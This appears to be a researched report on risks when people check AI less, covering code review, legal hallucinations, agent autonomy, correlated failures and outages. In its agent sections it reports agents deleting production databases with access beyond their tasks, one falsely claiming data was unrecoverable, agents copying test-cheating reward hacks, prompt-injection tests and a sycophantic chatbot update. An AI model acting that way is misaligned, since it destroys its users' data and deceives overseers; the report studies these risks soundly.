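The company produced about three times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled twice as many on average. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly.

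This is good evidence against the idea that reduced human review leads directly to worse results. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the models may have made fewer errors. Developers were also not approving AI-written code without scrutiny. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance.

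Reversals only count faults that someone noticed, however, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, but the data do not show whether developers were fixing old problems or new ones. The share of changes that were reversed did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold.

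The firm paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its results may be better than average. But reduced human review is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Longer changes would explain part of the decline, since making the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the rate.

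### Invented citations in court

Legal filings are a rare public record of failed checks. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Anyone can detect an invented case by looking it up, so usually nobody has checked the ones that reach a judge.

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world about AI-hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Growth has slowed, with Charlotin logging 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the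 first part of the fourth.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 376 cases would be about 1 in 2,700 if there were a million such filings in the quarter, and 1 in 27,000 if there were ten million. The count of failures is also incomplete, because Charlotin mainly includes cases where a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. That leaves out fake citations that the judge and the other side overlooked, and those that a colleague caught before filing.

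The decline is still informative because AI use in legal work appears to be growing. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, the rate of detected failures per AI-assisted filing probably fell faster than the number of cases. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Fines and publicity may also have led people to check AI's work, and judges may have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

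The database is weaker evidence about professional review than headlines about careless lawyers suggest. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Without a chatbot, they might have filed something worse or nothing at all. Her article also describes arguments that hurt the client in ways a reader can't discover by looking up a citation.

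### Whether doctors lose the skill

A reviewer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, and people may lose that knowledge if a machine does the work for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

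Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

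The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and looked less attentively without them. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would use AI or when, so something else could have changed between the two periods. If doctors preferred to use the new system on patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The adjusted analysis still showed a decline, but it could account only for differences the hospitals had recorded. The review's search found no other study that measured this loss of skill directly.

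A Norwegian trial has since tested the question more directly and found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

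| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Most of their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 later examinations, which raised the final average. The doctors seem to have neither gained nor lost skill from using the system.

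The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. The Norwegian study counted polyps of 5 mm or more, which are easier to see than the smaller growths also included in the Polish figure. A trial that randomly assigned experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested them all without it, would give a much clearer answer.

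Hospitals also have to weigh any loss against the benefit while the system is on. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If a hospital gained those 12.5 percentage points with AI and lost the 6 points from the Polish study without it, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in more than about a third of its colonoscopies. The loss would matter most during a breakdown, or when the system missed a growth that the doctor would once have seen.

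### Influence over institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that decisions to check less or delegate more, even if each is sensible for the person who makes it, could together leave people with little say in how whole institutions run. According to the paper, economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could strike, quit or refuse. If AI does most of the work, people lose some of that leverage, even if elections and shareholder meetings carry on as before. Competition makes it hard to avoid delegating, because a company or state that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose to one that doesn't.

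On this account, a catastrophe could follow from current incentives as AI gradually improves, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. As with the railways of 1914, the expected-harm formula would not account for it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for leaving out mechanisms, and observes that they combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. This combination is probably the weakest point in the argument for them. People who are losing jobs, income or control usually notice, and for much of the process they would still have votes, courts, property and the ability to switch systems off. They could slow AI down or change how institutions use it, as workers and voters have done with earlier technologies. To be convincing, the scenario needs an explanation of why these reactions would fail everywhere, and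 for long enough that people could no longer recover their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people resist only what they can see. Courts reacted to invented citations because an opponent can look each one up and a judge can punish whoever filed it. The software company officially measured success by the number of accepted code changes, which kept rising while people read less and less of the code.

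## What changes when AI can act inside other software?

Reviewers can stop a mistake only if they see it before it takes effect. Many companies now let AI agents update records, run code and send messages directly, and people check the results afterwards or not at all. An agent may make mistakes no more often than the same model in a chat window, but its mistakes can do more damage, and the agent may take dozens more steps before anyone notices the first mistake.

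### One wrong address at four levels of access

Suppose a car rental company has two customers with the name Ana Silva, and a model confuses them and gives one the other's address. The cost of the mistake depends on the access the company has given the model:

| What the model can do | What happens to the wrong address | How to put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions in a chat | An employee reads it and may notice, perhaps because Ms Silva is on the phone | Ignore it |
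| Draft a change for approval | It takes effect only if an employee approves it | Reject the draft |
| Write to the customer database | Everyone who opens the record sees it | Restore the old address, if the database keeps one |
| Set off other automated systems | The billing software sends invoices there, and a debt collector follows when nobody pays | Correct every system, refund the fees and repair Ms Silva's credit record |

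An AI model can make the same mistake whatever its permissions, but those permissions determine how far the mistake can spread without a human decision. Limiting the model to drafts that a person must approve offers less protection than it seems to, because people who have approved many correct drafts tend to read the next one less carefully.

Some effects are also easier to reverse than others. A database that keeps old versions can restore the address in seconds, but nobody can take back an invoice that showed a stranger where and when Ms Silva drove.

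The harm also grows the longer an error goes undetected. If the model writes ten wrong addresses a day and employees find each one after a day on average, the database contains about ten at any time. If they take 90 days, it contains about 900, and a monthly billing run will send about three invoices to each wrong address before anyone corrects it.

The company could prevent much of this harm without a better model, for example by asking customers to confirm a new address before the billing software uses it. Direct access can also reduce the number of wrong addresses in the database if the model makes fewer mistakes than the employees who used to enter addresses, and people find its mistakes as quickly as they found the employees' mistakes.

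### Errors over many steps

An agent usually needs many steps to finish a task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing N steps without an error is p^N. For 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the chance falls below half at 69 steps. It treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely.

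Agents complete long tasks much more reliably when they can correct their own errors. Suppose an agent checks its work after every step and repairs any error it finds. If it finds half of them, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and 78% of 50-step tasks end without one. If it finds nine in ten, 95% of tasks do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a mathematical model in which success over long runs depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects and repairs errors.

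Real agents can do worse or better on long tasks than they would if their errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long. It completed only 22.2%, apparently because agents tend to stick with a wrong idea once they have adopted it. But the average for all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to roughly a third.

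The same question affects how to read METR's "time horizons", which give the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If so, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting a little over three hours, but 99% only of tasks lasting about nine minutes.

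Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing different tasks cannot show this. If some kinds of task are easy for an agent and others hard, the long tasks it completes will mostly be the easy kind, and the chance of failure will appear to decline even if it is constant within each task.

Recovery also requires that someone notices the error. A programming agent can often run tests to find errors, but many documents have no equivalent check. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits in 52 professional fields. Even the leading models in spring 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The damage came from occasional severe errors that gave no warning, and was equivalent to a compounding loss of about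 1.4% per interaction.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of other software, such as editing a file or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

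By these figures, most agent actions seem fairly safe, but at a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would still include 8,000 irreversible ones. Claude itself classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. The company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, or see how separate calls combined into a longer task. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex goals, where mistakes are probably harder to spot, compared with 87% for the simplest.

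The study also covered Claude Code, the programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

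That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust and better products contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If there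 is an overhang, the risk from agents can rise between model releases because people give existing models more freedom.

The size of the gap is hard to establish. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. A user who gives the model only much easier tasks, which it fails less often, may be making good use of it.

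By the summer, people were giving Claude Code more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other apps.

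Anthropic has evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous actions than the average user does. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so people may do better on real projects.

### Two deleted databases

Anthropic grades the severity of agents' actions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, while deleting rows from a production database, the live one a business runs on, scores 7. Agents have deleted whole production databases in at least two well-documented cases.

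In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools. The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it also had access to the production database. According to Tom's Hardware, it deleted that database and its thousands of entries during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

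The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions already explained how to restore an earlier version, including its database. The AI Incident Database records that the false claim delayed the recovery. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

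The second case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which took nine seconds. The volume contained the production database and its backups.

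Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one purpose. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed but that the company's website did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the agent had far more access than its task required.

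PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the separate payment system kept billing them. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

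Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so the same mistake by the same model would now be much less severe. Crane's set-up also included written instructions against destructive actions, but these didn't prevent the deletion. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the instructions it had broken.

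The two incidents show that an agent can turn a minor obstacle into a disaster if its access extends beyond the task. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents destroy data, or whether they do it more often than people, who also delete databases by accident.

### When outsiders exploit the agent's access

Some errors are harmless until someone exploits them. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, where anyone can upload a package under an unused name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally produces only an error message, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the same command installs the attacker's code.

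Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this opportunity arises by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models and comparing the recommended packages with lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The researchers then took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore find out in advance which names a model is likely to recommend.

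The simple safeguard of checking that a package exists before installing it fails once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. A careful programmer might still notice that the package is a day old and has no other users. When an agent installs packages automatically, the programmer has no chance to notice these signs, and they will be missed unless someone has built a check for them into the agent.

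The problem persists, but known attacks are rare. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of the registered packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others.

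Invented names can also spread from one agent to another. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes one that people had copied into 237 software projects, in files that tell agents how to carry out tasks. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. A few downloads a day continued after the usual automatic scans ended, probably because agents were following the instructions in those files.

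Attackers can also target agents through the text those agents read. An agent that handles email or browses the web reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The worst result is usually a misleading summary if the model can only summarise the text, but a model that can also open private files and send messages might give away confidential data.

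Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when it had full access and 5.8% when it used OpenAI's comparable automatic review. By the rule of three, no successes in 720 attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. The real bound is higher because the attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios, and attackers can invent new ones.

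### When agents copy one another

The p^N formula assumes that an agent's chance of error is fixed, but that chance can depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but it was told not to cheat by writing code just to pass.

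In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A safety test on single agents would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheats in a team.

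Detecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of them in the file still cheated. This may be partly because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Approval also matters, since adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

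Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the task changed to a second problem. In a separate experiment where agents continued in the same conversation, however, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

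The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments made cheating unusually tempting because honest work could not pass, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. How often agents in real companies start such a chain is unknown. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop the copying.

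## Why can one fault affect many people and organisations at once?

In Vaid's experiments, failures clustered because the agents could see one another's work. Failures can also cluster among users who have no contact with each other, if they depend on the same model, update or data centre. Such clusters can overwhelm an organisation that could cope with the same number of failures spread over time.

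### How correlation changes the worst days

Suppose a model makes N decisions a day, each of which fails with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the failures are related. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two decisions. It is 0 if one failure gives no information about another, and 1 if all the decisions fail or succeed together. In the formula, each of the N decisions contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the other N − 1 decisions.

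The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical day and the average. For 1,000 decisions with a 1% failure rate, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a weak correlation between failures has a large effect because 1,000 decisions form about half a million pairs. With a correlation of 0.1, if one decision has failed, the chance that another has also failed is about 11% instead of 1%.

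In the simplest pattern with that correlation, a model works perfectly on most days but fails in 10.9% of decisions on about one day in eleven. Each bad day has about 109 failures. Suppose a hospital's staff can correct 20 failures a day before anyone gets hurt. If failures are independent, they exceed 20 on fewer than one day in 500, so the staff correct practically all of them. In the clustered pattern, the staff correct 20 of the 109, and about four in five go uncorrected. A bank that has sent out wrong statements might correct them over the following week, but a hospital often can't postpone treatment.

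Insurers usually become safer as they grow, because good and bad luck even out over many customers. With a million independent policies and a 1% chance of a claim on each, an insurer expects 10,000 claims a year and will almost never receive more than 10,400. If claims follow the clustered pattern, a bad year brings about 109,000 claims, or eleven times the average. An insurer with 1,000 policies faces the same multiple, so selling more policies no longer makes an insurer safer.

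A company can estimate p from a few thousand decisions, but to estimate ρ it needs data from days when many decisions went wrong together, and a new system may not have had such a day yet.

### When firms share a screening tool

Shared software can also make decisions worse even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple hiring market in which two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, their rankings contain the same mistakes.

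As an illustration, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are all equally good. Each firm's own evaluator puts her at the top of the list 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise she is too far down for anyone to hire her. If both firms use their own evaluators, the second firm has a fresh 50% chance of finding her when the first has missed her, so one of them hires her 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm works from the same list and misses her too, so the figure is only 70%. Each firm's own chance of hiring her is:

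| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each has a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have had without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down.

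Their theorem rests on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either must on average be better than the second choice on the same list. A firm that hires second must also be better off if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

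The harmful range may be narrow, and the theorem doesn't show that real algorithms fall within it. In the example above, both firms lose only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, and above it, sharing the algorithm beats two separate evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm, does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. How large the loss can be in other models is an open question.

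### The same person rejected everywhere

When firms share a hiring tool, they may all reject the same people, even if they hire equally good people overall. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same individuals or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. They proposed that sharing components such as training data or a model increases it. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably did so. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the adaptation method.

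When employers rank applicants in the same way, far more people can be left without any interview. If 20 employers each interview a quarter of the applicants and choose independently, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview. If all 20 use the same ranking for the same kind of job, 75% get none.

Employers could avoid this by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested on mostly ten-choice questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

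Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often the two models fail on the same question, so they are not values of ρ in the variance formula. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer can be much more tempting than the others. If the official answer is mistaken, two models that both answer correctly would count as sharing an error.

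The results still weaken the case for a common safeguard, having a second company's model check the first one's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

They also simulated hiring with 20 models, 60 real résumés and 30 real job descriptions. When each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That was far fewer than if all the employers had used the same model, but far more than if they had chosen applicants independently. Some of the people who got no interview may have been unsuited to the job.

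The shared model looks better in a second simulation, in which each of 30 employers hired exactly one person. Because the number of jobs was fixed, anyone rejected by every employer left a place for someone else. Applicants the model favoured got several offers and could take the job they liked best. On average, applicants who found work got the jobs they most wanted when all employers used the same model, although that excludes everyone who found none. Using the same model also helped people who could apply to only a few employers. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when employers ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when employers all used the same model.

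Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. The recent models made fewer mistakes than randomly selected models would, though their mistakes were more alike. All these results come from simulations, and Kim and colleagues observe that few researchers have studied real companies that share hiring algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument also applies to lending, where a person rejected by every lender would be unable to borrow at all.

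### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to one model changed the advice that people around the world received. ChatGPT had a single default personality and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

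According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memories of earlier chats and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score that answers receive during training. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

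Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

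Users noticed within days that the model agreed with them too much. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes their complaints and a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT supplied slogans celebrating hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. That took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted about five days.

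A larger trial of the same kind might not have prevented the problem. The behaviour was common enough for a small group of users to encounter, but OpenAI measured success partly by whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Claude's users similarly gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead them. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

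OpenAI did not say how many people acted on bad advice during those days. Flattery from friends is at least as common as flattery from chatbots, but a chatbot can become more flattering to millions of people on the same day.

### Dependence on one provider

People and companies that rely on the same provider's model can also lose access to it at the same time. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, had errors and delays for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against traffic-flooding attacks then caused a second wave of disruption.

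The University of Colorado Boulder was one of the customers affected by the fault. In *Service Restored* (2026), its IT department warned that requests might fail intermittently and advised people to wait a few minutes and try again. Someone drafting an essay can tolerate that delay, but if a clinic's records software queries the model at every visit, the harm depends on whether staff can still do the work without it and whether they know that the model's checks have stopped.

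OpenAI had at least two other disruptions within the same week. It reported that cloud maintenance on 19 July made one regional copy of a database unavailable, and some people could not load their conversations for about an hour. It also reported that an incompatible configuration update on 25 July disrupted logins and other functions in two episodes totalling about an hour and a half. None of the three faults was in a language model, so no test of a model's abilities could have revealed them.

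A fault at a provider doesn't always affect everyone who depends on that provider. When Anthropic's Claude chatbot and apps went down on 2 March 2026, businesses that had built Claude's models into their own systems were unaffected, according to Carrier Management (2026). Anthropic said then that it was struggling with "unprecedented demand". Heavy use can itself be a shared cause of failure. If one service goes down and its users all switch to another, they could overload that one too.

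A government order can also make a model unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

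Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow.

The documented effects on customers are mostly complaints and interrupted projects. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the order cut short security teams' experiments with Mythos, which companies were using to find flaws in software and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The article does not measure how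 much work was lost or how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

The order probably stopped far less work than it would have if thousands of companies had been using the model for a year. Few companies can have built Fable 5 deeply into their routines in three days, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. When Fable 5 returned, a new safeguard blocked harmless programming requests more often than before and passed them to an older model.

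### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages or technical errors within days of each other. Microsoft's outage disrupted email and workplace tools around the world, and a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

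Such a cluster can happen by chance. If major outages occurred independently at an average of one a week, roughly one year in six would have a calendar week with five or more. The true average is unknown, so this calculation doesn't rule out a link.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding more security flaws, and organisations are racing to repair them before attackers can exploit them. Hurried repairs can introduce new faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching, but Microsoft said a failed server upgrade was part of the cause of its outage. If many organisations hurry in the same month, each is more likely to fail that month, so their outages become correlated even if they share no software.

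### When a shared model is still the better choice

A shared model may leave people better off, even though its failures cluster, if it fails much less often than the systems it replaces. Suppose it lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.2% of 1,000 daily decisions but raises the correlation between failures from 0 to 0.1. The average falls from ten failures a day to two. In the simple pattern used above, about 102 failures happen on one day in 51, and none on the other days.

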